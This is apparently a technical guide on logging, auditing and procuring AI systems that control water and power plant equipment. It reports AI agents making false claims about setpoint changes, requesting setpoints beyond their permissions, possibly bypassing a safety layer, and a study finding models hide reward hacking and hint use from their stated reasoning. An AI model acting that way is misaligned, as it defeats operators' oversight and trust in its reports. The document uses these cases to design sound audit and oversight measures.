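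The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a shared vocabulary, which suppliers can extend with their own fields. It includes a confidence score for detections, which suits an AI that defends a network. The schema doesn't standardise how products calculate this score, so scores from two products aren't comparable.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records a task as a trace, which is a tree of timed steps. Its conventions for AI agents include names for the agent, the model that generated the response and each tool the agent called. This is the best of these formats for following an agent through a long task. But many organisations keep only a sample of traces to save money, and by default the conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses. An operator who wants to use the traces as evidence has to change both settings.

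None of these formats has standard fields for the threshold in force, the refused command and the physical result together. A plant can keep its existing formats and add one record per AI decision, with an identifier that also appears in the other logs.

### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July, so a buyer should check its status before citing it in a contract.

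The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in November 2025 lists the typical parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. Events that trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, model drift and human intervention. The draft requires suppliers to choose which events to log according to risk and to justify the choice in their technical documentation. Where risk requires it and the technology allows, an investigator must be able to trace entries to one another.

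The draft lets the supplier set most of the numbers. It recommends timestamps but does not require them, and their accuracy only has to suit the type of event. Its example data structure is optional, so two compliant suppliers could produce incompatible log files.

The introduction also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to save the AI's raw inputs from the start. If an engineer realises after an overflow that the log should have included the pump's power consumption, it is too late to collect the readings from before the overflow.

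A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for public comment in May 2026. According to the German engineering association VDE, the standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers the events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. It is meant to support compliance with the AI Act's logging rules. The European versions of both standards are planned for publication in mid-2027, which would give suppliers only about six months before the rules apply to water and electricity.

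### A complete record of one setpoint change

The research proposals mostly agree on what a record should contain. Kang and colleagues would store the inputs, the model and policy versions, the confidence score, the actions considered, the command carried out and any human override. They would also link each action to an AI bill of materials, a list of every model, prompt, plug-in and rule set in the system. If a supplier changes only the prompt, the model version stays the same but the AI may behave differently.

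In a log record for the hot afternoon, the level is 3.70 metres and falling, the pump is off, and the AI predicts that the level will drop below 3.30 metres that evening.

| Field | Value | Already in another plant record? |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | TANK-0714-0042 | No |
| AI's identity | Account "tank-ai", which no other program or person uses | Only its login |
| Versions | Model 4.2, policy 17, safety limits 9 | Partly |
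| Inputs | Level 3.70 m, pump off, forecast 34 °C; hash of the full input file | Partly |
| Judgement | Without a change, the level will fall below 3.30 m tonight | No |
| Confidence | 0.62 | No |
| Threshold in force | 0.40 | No |
| First command | Raise setpoint to 4.60 m; refused at 14:00:01.2 | No |
| Reason for refusal | Exceeds the daily limit of 0.30 m | No |
| Second command | Raise setpoint to 4.30 m; passed all checks at 14:00:02.8 | No |
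| Approval | Not required, because the confidence is above the threshold | No |
| Value before | 4.00 m, set by operator 7 | Yes |
| Value after | 4.30 m, read back from the PLC at 14:00:03.4 | Yes |
| Outcome | Lowest level 3.50 m; estimate without the change 3.17 m | Only the first figure |
| Reversal | Safety layer restored 4.00 m at 22:00:00 | Partly |

The figure of 3.17 metres is calculated, and the record should label it as an estimate because nobody can observe the level the tank would have had at the old setpoint. At that setpoint, the pump would have started 40 minutes later, when the level reached 3.5 metres, and the tank would have entered the evening with 33 centimetres less water, so the AI's judgement was probably right.

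The refused command is important because the AI requested twice the change that the plant received. If the log held only the executed command, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the AI had chosen the smaller change, when the safety layer had imposed it.

The hash in the inputs field is a fingerprint of the whole input file. It lets an auditor confirm that a stored file is the one the AI used, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If the operator keeps only the hash and the historian has dropped some of the readings, no surviving file will match. The operator must therefore also save an exact copy of the input file.

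Another option is to store references to evidence. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does this for AI agents in banks. In its example, an email that seems to impersonate a client requests a transfer of €184,000. The record contains a confidence of 0.71, references to the email and the alert, the tools the agent called, and the decision to send the case to a person. The log also includes every refused access request, with the rule it broke. The design hasn't yet been validated in production.

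Logs that refer to data instead of copying it avoid scattering copies of a client's emails. In a plant, however, a reference is useless if the data disappears before anyone checks it, as a breaker recording can after ten days. The software should copy such short-lived data into the AI's record when the AI acts.

A complete record can still be hard for an auditor to interpret. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a network defence that logs the network state, the chosen action, the time and the policy version for every decision. The state is a list of 64 numbers summarising recent logins around a suspicious machine. An engineer could rerun the decision with those numbers, but an auditor would also need the original logins to understand it.

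Kang and colleagues measure evidence completeness, the share of required items that are available at the time of an incident, and by default they accept 95%. A record that needs 20 items can therefore pass with one missing, even if it is the command. For an AI that controls equipment, the operator should not accept a record that lacks the command, its time, the value before or after, or the versions.

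The outcome of an action and any reversal come hours after the action, so software should record them in new entries with the same record identifier. If it edited the first entry instead, an auditor couldn't distinguish an honest addition from a falsification. Judgements that lead to no action need a shorter entry with the time, inputs, score and threshold, so that engineers can later look for missed actions.

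### How a two-second error reverses cause and effect

The entries in a log often come from several computers, each with its own clock. Suppose an AI stops a pump and the pressure in the pipe falls 0.8 seconds later. If the PLC's clock is right but the AI server's clock is two seconds fast, the log will show the pressure falling 1.2 seconds before the AI stopped the pump.

| Event | True time | Clock | Recorded time |
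|---|---|---|---|
| AI sends the stop command | 03:00:00.0 | AI server | 03:00:02.0 |
| Pressure falls | 03:00:00.8 | PLC | 03:00:00.8 |

Sorting the log by recorded time puts the pressure drop 1.2 seconds before the AI stops the pump. An investigator could conclude that the AI responded sensibly to a burst main, when in fact the AI caused the drop by stopping the pump.

Computers usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The AI's server sends a request to a time server and notes when it left (t₁). The time server notes when the request arrived (t₂) and when its reply left (t₃), and the AI's server notes when the reply arrived (t₄). The correction is

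((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

Suppose the AI's server sends a time request at 10:00:00.000 by its own clock. The time server receives it at 09:59:58.010 and replies at 09:59:58.011, and the reply arrives at 10:00:00.021 by the AI server's clock. Subtracting the AI server's times from the time server's gives −1.990 seconds for the request and −2.010 seconds for the reply. The correction is their average, −2.000 seconds. This assumes that both messages take equally long to travel. If they don't, the correction can be off by up to 10 milliseconds, half their total travel time.

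NTP typically keeps clocks on a local network within a few milliseconds of each other. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can keep them within less than a microsecond with suitable equipment, and grid operators use it to compare electrical waveforms from different places. The tank's level rises about three millimetres a minute, so even a two-second clock error would not harm the process. The tank's operator needs accurate clocks mainly to establish the order of commands, alarms and network events.

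Timestamps from two clocks can establish the order of events only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' possible errors. A gap of 0.8 seconds is enough if each clock is accurate to ten milliseconds, but not if each could be wrong by a second. The log should therefore include each clock's estimated error. Syslog has a standard field for this, which also indicates whether the clock was synchronised.

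Correcting a fast clock can also make events appear out of order. If software moves the clock back two seconds in one step, an event just after the correction gets an earlier timestamp than one just before it, even in the same log. Running the clock slightly slow until it is right avoids this. Each log entry should also have a sequence number, which preserves the order of entries even when the clock changes.

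An investigator can sometimes establish the order of events without relying on clocks. If the same PLC logs the command's identifier on arrival and then the pressure drop, the investigator can tell from the order of the entries that the command came first, even if the exact time of either is unknown.

### Hash chains

An intruder who has misused the AI, or an employee who lowered a threshold without permission, may want to delete the evidence from the log. A hash chain makes such deletions detectable. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different code, and the function is designed to prevent anyone from finding a second text with the same code.

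1. The software calculates the hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. It joins the second entry to the first hash, calculates the hash of the combination and stores that.
3. It continues in the same way, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that neither the AI nor the log's administrators can alter.
5. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and compares the result with that outside copy.

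A simplified example shows why changing one log entry changes the hashes after it. Suppose each hash is the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the new entry, starting from 0, and the entries are three setpoints in decimetres: 40, 43 and 40. The first hash is 40. The second is 23, from 7 × 40 + 43 = 323, and the third is 01, from 7 × 23 + 40 = 201. If someone changes the 43 to 42, the second hash becomes 22 and the third becomes 94, which no longer matches the original 01. This rule is easy to cheat because many other entries also give 01. With SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find a different entry that gives the same hash.

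The fourth step is essential because a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent false chain, or cut off the last entries without breaking the chain. Comparing the log with the outside copies reveals both. If the software sends a copy every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour unnoticed.

For high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues also recommend a one-way channel, such as a data diode, which physically lets data pass in only one direction. An intruder on the AI's server could then add false entries to the log but couldn't access existing ones. But the log can't confirm receipt, so the AI's server can't detect lost entries. Numbering the entries at least makes gaps visible in the log.

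### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check for a single entry. An AI that makes a judgement every minute produces about 526,000 entries a year. To check one from January against December's latest hash, the auditor needs all the entries in between. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. For eight entries:

1. The software calculates a hash for each entry.
2. It combines hashes 1 and 2 into a new hash, then 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8.
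3. It combines these four hashes into two, one for entries 1 to 4 and one for entries 5 to 8.
4. It combines those two into a single hash, the root, and sends the root to an outside party.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2, and the one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. For a year of entries, 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough. The operator can also show one entry to an outsider without disclosing the others.

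### Why an intact log can still be false

Neither method can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the level sensor is stuck at 3.40 metres, the hash chain preserves the wrong level. Joo and Kim's agents made false claims about setpoint changes in their reports, and a hash chain would have protected those claims against tampering.

Log entries about commands should come from the safety layer, and the value recorded after a change should come from the PLC. A second measurement can check whether the readings are correct.

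Hashes can't reveal a command that was never logged. If the AI has a second route to the PLC that bypasses the safety layer, a command can reach the pump without appearing in the log. An independent count can expose the omission. If the PLC counted twelve setpoint changes in a day and the log contains eleven, one is missing. Copies of the hashes kept outside the system prove that an entry existed by the time its hash was copied, so nobody can invent a favourable approval after an accident and backdate it.

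### Do a language model's stated reasons explain its action?

Unlike other AI systems, language models can write a reason for each action, and many produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The log can store this text as an explanation, but the text may leave out what actually influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned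 doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models date from early 2025 and were answering quiz questions, so the percentages don't transfer to a waterworks. The result does show that an auditor can't rule out an influence just because the AI's reasoning doesn't mention it. If a supplier's note in the plant documentation swayed the AI, the log might contain only a plausible explanation based on the weather.

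Sometimes one model makes a decision and another explains it. In SENTINEL-RL, a trained policy chooses the next investigative step, and a language model then turns the choice into a narrative for the analyst. A second language model checks that the proposal cites enough evidence. This check can catch an unsupported proposal, but the narrative is still the first language model's interpretation of the policy's choice.

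The model's written reason for an action is still worth keeping. It shows what a reviewer read before approving the action, and it can reveal that the model misread a sensor. The log should label the reason as generated text, keep it separate from the measured facts, and record when the model wrote it. A reason written before the action is better evidence than one requested after an overflow, because the later prompt may reveal what went wrong.

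Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the input it mentions. Suppose the model attributes the higher setpoint to the forecast of 34 °C. The engineers load the saved inputs into a copy of the same model, change the forecast to 20 °C and run the model 20 times, because a language model's answers can vary. If it still raises the setpoint in 19 of the runs, the forecast was probably not decisive. The test requires the exact model, prompt and settings, so engineers can't run it if the supplier has withdrawn that version and the operator has no copy.

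### Storage for one site

ISO/IEC warn in the draft that logging adds cost and can slow the AI down. For most process AI, the storage at least is cheap. Here is an estimate for the tank, with assumed sizes:

| Data | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Short record of every judgement | 1,440 a day, 5 kilobytes each | 2.6 GB |
| Full record of every action | 5 a day, 50 kilobytes each | 0.1 GB |
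| Language-model prompts and answers | 144 a day, 200 kilobytes each | 10.5 GB |
| Copies of the forecasting model | 12 versions, 500 megabytes each | 6 GB |
| All network traffic | 10 megabits a second | 39,000 GB |

The first four rows total about 19 gigabytes a year, so ten years of data fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping everything is therefore simpler than deciding what to delete, unless the records contain personal data. If the site runs its own large language model, each saved version can add hundreds of gigabytes.

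Network traffic takes the most storage, and an AI that defends the network bases its decisions on it. The traffic would fill a one-terabyte disk in about nine days. The operator can let new traffic overwrite the oldest and permanently save only the traffic from ten minutes before to ten minutes after each action. That takes 1.5 gigabytes per action, or 2.7 terabytes a year at five actions a day. This method loses the traffic around any attack that the AI missed, unless somebody notices the attack within the nine days.

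### When the log fills or fails

The ISO/IEC draft requires suppliers to document how the AI system reacts to a failure such as a full log, but it doesn't prescribe a reaction. The software can overwrite the oldest entries, discard new ones or stop the AI. An attacker could exploit any of these by causing thousands of harmless events to fill the log. Depending on the reaction, this would erase old evidence, prevent new entries or switch off the defence.

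If the AI's action records have their own storage, a flood of failed logins can't fill the space they need. One gigabyte holds 20,000 full action records, enough for eleven years at five a day. An alert when the storage is 80% full gives staff time to respond before it runs out.

To make sure that no action goes unrecorded, the safety layer can write the entry before it sends the command:

1. It stores the intended command and waits for confirmation that the entry is safely on disk.
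2. It sends the command to the PLC.
3. It reads the value back and stores the result as a second entry.

If the first step fails, the layer refuses the command and the PLC continues with its usual program. If the server crashes between the first and third steps, the log contains an intention but no result. The software has to read the current setpoint when it restarts, because the log doesn't show whether the command reached the PLC. It should also log the gap, so that an auditor doesn't assume that no actions took place during that time.

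Refusing every command that cannot be logged is right for setpoint changes, where a delay does little harm, but dangerous when the AI has to stop a pump within seconds and its log server has just failed. For such urgent actions, the safety layer can keep a small log on the same machine and forward the entries when the server returns. The operator must decide in advance whether the AI should act without a record if the local log fails too. If a tank is about to overflow, the AI should stop the pump even if it cannot log the action.

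## What to settle in procurement

A utility that lets an AI act alone needs to see its confidence scores, change its thresholds and export its logs. The supplier decides whether the product allows this, and the utility has most influence over that decision before it signs the contract. After signing, it connects the AI to the plant, trains its staff and gives up some of its old routines, which makes the AI expensive to replace. If replacing it would cost €80,000, the supplier can charge almost that much for a log export that it might have included free to win the sale.

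CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) is a guide for buyers of OT products, with contributions from eleven partner organisations. It warns that a manufacturer may keep operating data where the owner can't reach it, use the warranty to restrict upgrades and security tests, or sell security functions as an extra service.

### Eight questions for the supplier

A salesperson's assurance is hard to enforce, so each answer should go into the contract with a test that the product can fail.

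| Question | Acceptable answer | Poor answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets each threshold, and who may change it? | The operator, for each class of action; the log records every change | The supplier adjusts one threshold for all customers | Change one threshold and check that both the AI's behaviour and the log change |
| What does the score mean, and on what data did the supplier calibrate it? | The probability that a stated judgement is right, with results from similar plants | A "proprietary index" from 0 to 100 | Run the AI on the buyer's own past readings and compare scores with known outcomes |
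| Which actions can the operator disable? | Each one separately, at any time | All or none, through the supplier's helpdesk | Disable pump stops, simulate an overflow and check that no stop command reaches the PLC |
| How do staff reverse each action, how fast, and who has rehearsed it? | A written procedure with times measured at a similar site | "There is an undo button" | Time a technician who hasn't seen the fault before |
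| Who owns the logs, and can the buyer read them without the supplier? | The buyer, in an open format with every field explained | A web portal shows the last 30 days | Ask an outsider to reconstruct one action from exported files |
| What notice and retesting does a model update trigger? | 30 days' notice, a trial version and a right to refuse | Updates install themselves | Send a harmless update and check that the old version runs until staff accept the new one |
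| Does the system work without the supplier's cloud? | It runs on site, or the PLC takes over within a stated time | The PLC waits for instructions | Unplug the internet connection for a day |
| Who pays for a false-positive action? | The contract names the losses, the limit and the evidence | The supplier calls every command "advice" and excludes all losses | Work out the payment for an invented incident together |

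Operators can misuse control over the thresholds. On a busy night, one might lower the threshold for switching level sensors from 0.91 to 0.6 so that the AI asks fewer questions. The product should therefore require a second person to confirm each threshold change. A supplier can also reasonably limit its guarantees to thresholds that both sides have tested.

A supplier that explains its calibration well will say which plants and seasons the data came from, and in what share of cases something was really wrong. Even if the supplier calibrated its confidence score honestly at large waterworks with two new sensors in every tank, that is weak evidence that the score will be reliable in a town with one old sensor.

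Disabling an action doesn't always prevent its effect. If the AI is no longer allowed to stop a pump, it can still lower the setpoint from four metres to two, which causes the PLC to stop the pump. The language-model agents in Joo and Kim's plant often requested setpoints they had no permission to change, so the buyer should test whether the AI can achieve the effect of a disabled action indirectly.

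If the cloud connection fails, a temporary setting can stay in place. Suppose the AI raises the setpoint to 4.6 metres for a hot evening and the connection then fails for two weeks. The pump keeps working, but unless something restores the old value, water stands longer in the tank and its chlorine decays. The test should therefore cover the settings as well as the pump.

### What official documents ask of suppliers

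None of the main official documents for buyers covers all eight questions. In the joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand the following from OT suppliers:

- explicit details of the AI features, in the contract
- a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and information on where the models run
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
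- a policy on how the supplier may use, send and store the plant's data
- an answer on whether the product can run on site, or without constant access to the supplier's cloud
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, under the operator's control

The third demand is unusual and useful because ordinary disclosure rules cover only security flaws, and a model can be wrong about storms without having a security flaw. However, the agencies don't ask suppliers for an error rate. In their worked example, an operator considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms only have to be "rare". A supplier could argue that three a month are rare, so a contract needs to set a numerical limit on false alarms.

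*Secure by Demand* is more specific about records and updates. CISA advises buyers to choose products whose basic version logs all actions in open formats, with a timestamp, the account and an identifier that links related events. Owners should control when they install patches, and suppliers should test patches and report the results. CISA also suggests asking whether a product ignores commands that create known safety problems. The guide covers OT products in general, so an AI could meet its logging criteria without recording a confidence score.

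The standard IEC 62443-2-4 lists security capabilities that a plant owner can require of companies that integrate and maintain control systems. These cover areas such as remote access, patching and backup. A buyer can cite the standard in the contract with whoever installs the AI, but it gives no guidance on how often the AI may be wrong.

In North America, the grid standard CIP-013-3 obliges owners of high- and medium-impact systems to have a plan for supply chain risks. Under the text in NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024), their purchasing process must address six topics:

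1. notice of security incidents from the supplier
2. a coordinated response to those incidents
3. notice when a supplier's employee should lose access
4. disclosure of known vulnerabilities
5. checks that software and patches are authentic and unaltered
6. control of the supplier's remote access

An authentic, well-protected model with a badly calibrated confidence score would pass all six. The standard also does not cover the actual terms of the contract or whether the supplier keeps to them, so a utility can comply by following its plan even if the supplier refuses every request.

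A draft successor, CIP-013-4, would require a new risk assessment before deployment if the last one is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones. Owners would also have to reassess products periodically after deployment, according to *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026). NERC has until 21 May 2027 to finish the draft, and the standard would take effect at least 18 months after approval. Even then, a supplier that retrains a model every month could change it 24 times between the assessment and deployment.

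The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) comes closest to a ready-made contract. It is a working document for public bodies and doesn't represent the Commission's official position. Under its clauses, the supplier tests the AI against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties can set beforehand, and does so in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. Staff must be able to override the AI or stop it in a safe state. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification.

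The supplier controls the logs during the contract and hands them over when it ends. Real-time access is an optional clause. A utility that omits this clause from a five-year contract may have to demand an audit to investigate an overflow in the second year.

The annex on required accuracy contains only an instruction to describe it. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity an "empty shell" for this reason. The Commission could have explained how a buyer chooses a figure, even though a single figure would hardly suit every use of AI. For an AI that acts on a plant, the buyer can start from the costs of its mistakes.

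### Three questions as contract terms

Industrial buyers usually test equipment twice. A factory acceptance test takes place at the supplier's premises before delivery, and a site acceptance test follows installation at the plant. Here are sample terms for the AI that can stop the water tank's pump:

| Question | Contract term | Factory test | Site test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score mean? | At the agreed threshold, the AI makes at most one needless pump stop a year and misses at most 10% of stuck sensors | Replay three years of the utility's readings with no needless stop; detect all of 30 simulated stuck sensors | 60 days in shadow mode with no needless stop; detect all of ten readings frozen in the AI's copy of the data |
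| How do staff reverse an action? | They can restore the setpoint, the PLC's mode and network access within 15 minutes, without the supplier | A technician reverses ten prepared faults on a spare PLC | The shift on duty reverses three on the live system at a quiet time, one of them with the AI's server off |
| Can the buyer read the logs? | The utility can export a complete record of every executed and refused command within an hour | An outside engineer reconstructs 50 scripted commands, ten of them refused, from the files alone | Repeat with 20 commands while the supplier's access is off; executed commands match the PLC's own count |

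The three years in the first row come from the same reasoning as the sample sizes for error rates. If an AI made needless stops at random, once a year on average, the chance of three years without one would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so a replay with none is good evidence that the rate is lower. Likewise, an AI that missed 10% of stuck sensors would have a 4% chance of detecting 30 out of 30, if the cases are independent.

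Sixty days on site is too short to establish the annual rate of needless stops, since an AI that makes one a year would pass 85% of the time. The site period can still reveal problems that the replay can't, such as a wrong unit, a slow connection or a sensor that the utility has replaced since the replay data was recorded.

The factory test can also fail a good product. An AI that averages one needless stop every ten years has a 26% chance of making at least one in the three-year replay. The contract can allow a second attempt on different readings. A utility with eight years of data could give the supplier two years for tuning and keep two three-year sets hidden, one for each attempt. It should also check that its historian hasn't dropped small changes. If it has, the utility can start saving complete readings before it invites bids.

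For reversals, the 15 minutes start when staff decide to reverse the action, because a supplier can't guarantee how soon the utility's employees notice a mistake.

Tests only help the buyer if failure has a consequence. The utility might hold back 20% of the price until the AI passes on site, and cancel the contract after a second failure. Until it passes, the AI can run in shadow mode.

### When the supplier changes the model

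An AI that passes these tests may behave differently a few months later. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's update can change an AI's behavior without changing the baseline that grid owners must document under CIP-010, so a utility's change process may never detect it. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the update doesn't have to change anything on the utility's own computers.

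The European Commission's clauses require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition covers only changes that affect compliance or the AI's purpose and that the supplier didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. Monthly retraining that the supplier planned from the start might not qualify, even if it makes the AI much more likely to stop the pump.

A contract can avoid this argument by treating any change to the model, its instructions, its calibration or its default thresholds as an update. Sample terms for the tank could be:

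1. The supplier gives 30 days' written notice and explains what has changed.
2. It delivers the new version for a trial alongside the old one.
3. The utility runs both on its own bank of past cases and examines every difference.
4. The old version stays in control until the utility accepts the new one in writing.
5. The utility may keep the old version for up to 12 months, and may return to it within 90 days of an update.
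6. For an urgent security fix, 48 hours' notice is enough, but the AI only gives advice until the new version has passed the tests.

Suppliers have a fair objection to a longer right of refusal. If 50 customers each stay on a different version, the supplier has to fix every security flaw 50 times. The supplier may also build its product on another company's language model and lose access when that company retires the model. The buyer should ask how long the supplier's contract with that company guarantees access to the model, because the supplier can't reliably promise access for longer.

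### Who pays for a false-positive action

The European model clauses require the supplier to indemnify the utility against third-party claims over intellectual property and data protection, but not against damage from a needless pump stop or a flooded house. Without a specific term for such damage, the utility would rely on general contract and liability law, subject to any limit in the supplier's standard conditions. If that limit is one year's fee of €30,000 and an overflow costs €400,000, the utility or its insurer bears the other €370,000. Before signing, the utility should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers actions that no person approved.

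Making the supplier pay for every needless action sounds attractive, but it can make the AI too cautious. In the earlier pump example, a needless stop costs 100 and a missed one 400, so without a reviewer the AI should stop the pump above a probability of 0.2. Suppose the supplier has to pay the full cost of needless stops but only a tenth of the cost of missed ones. Its own losses are then 100 and 40, and they are lowest at a threshold of

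100 / (100 + 40) ≈ 0.71.

A supplier who controls the threshold would then save money by ignoring a 50% chance of an overflow. The contract can prevent this by setting both payments at the same share of the real costs, for example 20 and 80. The supplier's best threshold is then 0.2 again. If the parties can't agree on payments for missed actions, the utility has another reason to control the threshold itself.

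The cause of a mistake also affects who should pay. A reasonable contract might divide responsibility like this:

| Cause of the wrong action | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The AI misjudged valid readings, in conditions that the tests covered | The supplier, up to the agreed limit |
| The supplier installed an update without notice | The supplier, with a higher limit |
| The utility set a threshold outside the tested range | The utility |
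| The utility didn't report planned maintenance to the AI | The utility |
| A sensor failed in a way that the AI was supposed to detect | The supplier |
| A sensor failed in a way that neither side had tested | Both, in equal shares |

A utility that can't reliably report its maintenance schedule to the AI would lose many disputes under these terms. It would also struggle to win them if only the supplier held the logs, which are the main evidence of the cause. If the contract sets a small fixed payment for each needless pump stop, the parties can avoid arguing over minor losses and keep the detailed rules for serious ones.

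### Chinese open-weight models and the House report

A buyer should also find out who developed the model inside the product. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can rename such a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

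The recommendations aren't law, and the three companies the committees examined most closely (Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool maker Anysphere) don't run power grids or waterworks. The chairmen's comparison with telecoms equipment is more relevant to a utility. Small and rural carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

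For a utility, the immediate risk is that the rules will change before the contract ends. The contract can require the supplier to name every model in the product, announce any replacement, and pay for a substitute and its acceptance tests if a model becomes illegal. Grid owners already face a similar problem with equipment. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) describes a US order of 26 August that covers foreign-produced equipment for power systems at 69 kilovolts and above, including software and suppliers' remote access. Already installed equipment isn't exempt, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026).

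The chairmen also argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, acceptance tests would miss them too, and the utility would have to rely on its safety layer and a narrow scope for the model. But open weights let a utility keep its own copy of the model, run it without a cloud, refuse updates and rerun an old decision for an auditor. Buyers who rule out Chinese models should still seek these advantages, either by choosing an open-weight model developed elsewhere or by having the supplier deposit a copy of its model with a third party.

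### A small utility with little bargaining power

A town with one tank can't dictate terms to a large supplier, and the rules give it limited support. CIP-013-3 exempts grid owners that have no high- or medium-impact systems. Utility Dive reported that FERC approved a requirement, effective 1 April 2026, that owners of low-impact grid systems be able to identify and disable suppliers' remote access. A small grid owner can tell a supplier that this point isn't negotiable, but these standards don't cover waterworks.

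Standard documents reduce the work, and a supplier may accept published wording more readily than a clause written by the town's lawyer. CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025) condenses *Secure by Demand* into a short fact sheet with questions to ask, which a utility can attach to its request for bids. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a light version for AI that isn't high-risk and a commentary on adapting the clauses.

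Towns can also buy together. If ten utilities with similar tanks invite bids for one contract, the supplier stands to lose ten customers instead of one. The utilities can share the cost of the factory test and pool their readings, although each still needs a site test because its sensors and pump may differ. If a utility must buy alone, a one-year contract with an option to renew lets it renegotiate every year.

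The utility can add some protection without the supplier's agreement. A local engineer can program the PLC to reject setpoints below 3.8 or above 4.2 metres, record every change with its time and old value, and return the setpoint to 4 metres if the AI sends nothing for an hour. The float switch still stops the pump if all of this fails. The utility won't know the AI's confidence or reasons, but it can limit the damage, reverse a setpoint change and prove what the AI sent. This works only if the supplier has no access to the PLC's program.

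If the supplier won't reveal what the AI's confidence score means or let the utility set thresholds, the utility can buy the AI for advice only. An operator then enters each setpoint by hand, which is manageable for one tank with five changes a day. This also gives the utility a record of how often the advice was good, which it can use when the contract comes up for renewal.

The buyer can also decline the AI if an established technology would do the job. Suppose the tank's pump uses €40,000 of electricity a year and the AI would save 5%, or €2,000. If the licence costs €1,500 a year, only €500 is left for acceptance tests, log storage and drills. A timer that fills the tank when electricity is cheap might save nearly as much, and an engineer can check its program in an afternoon.
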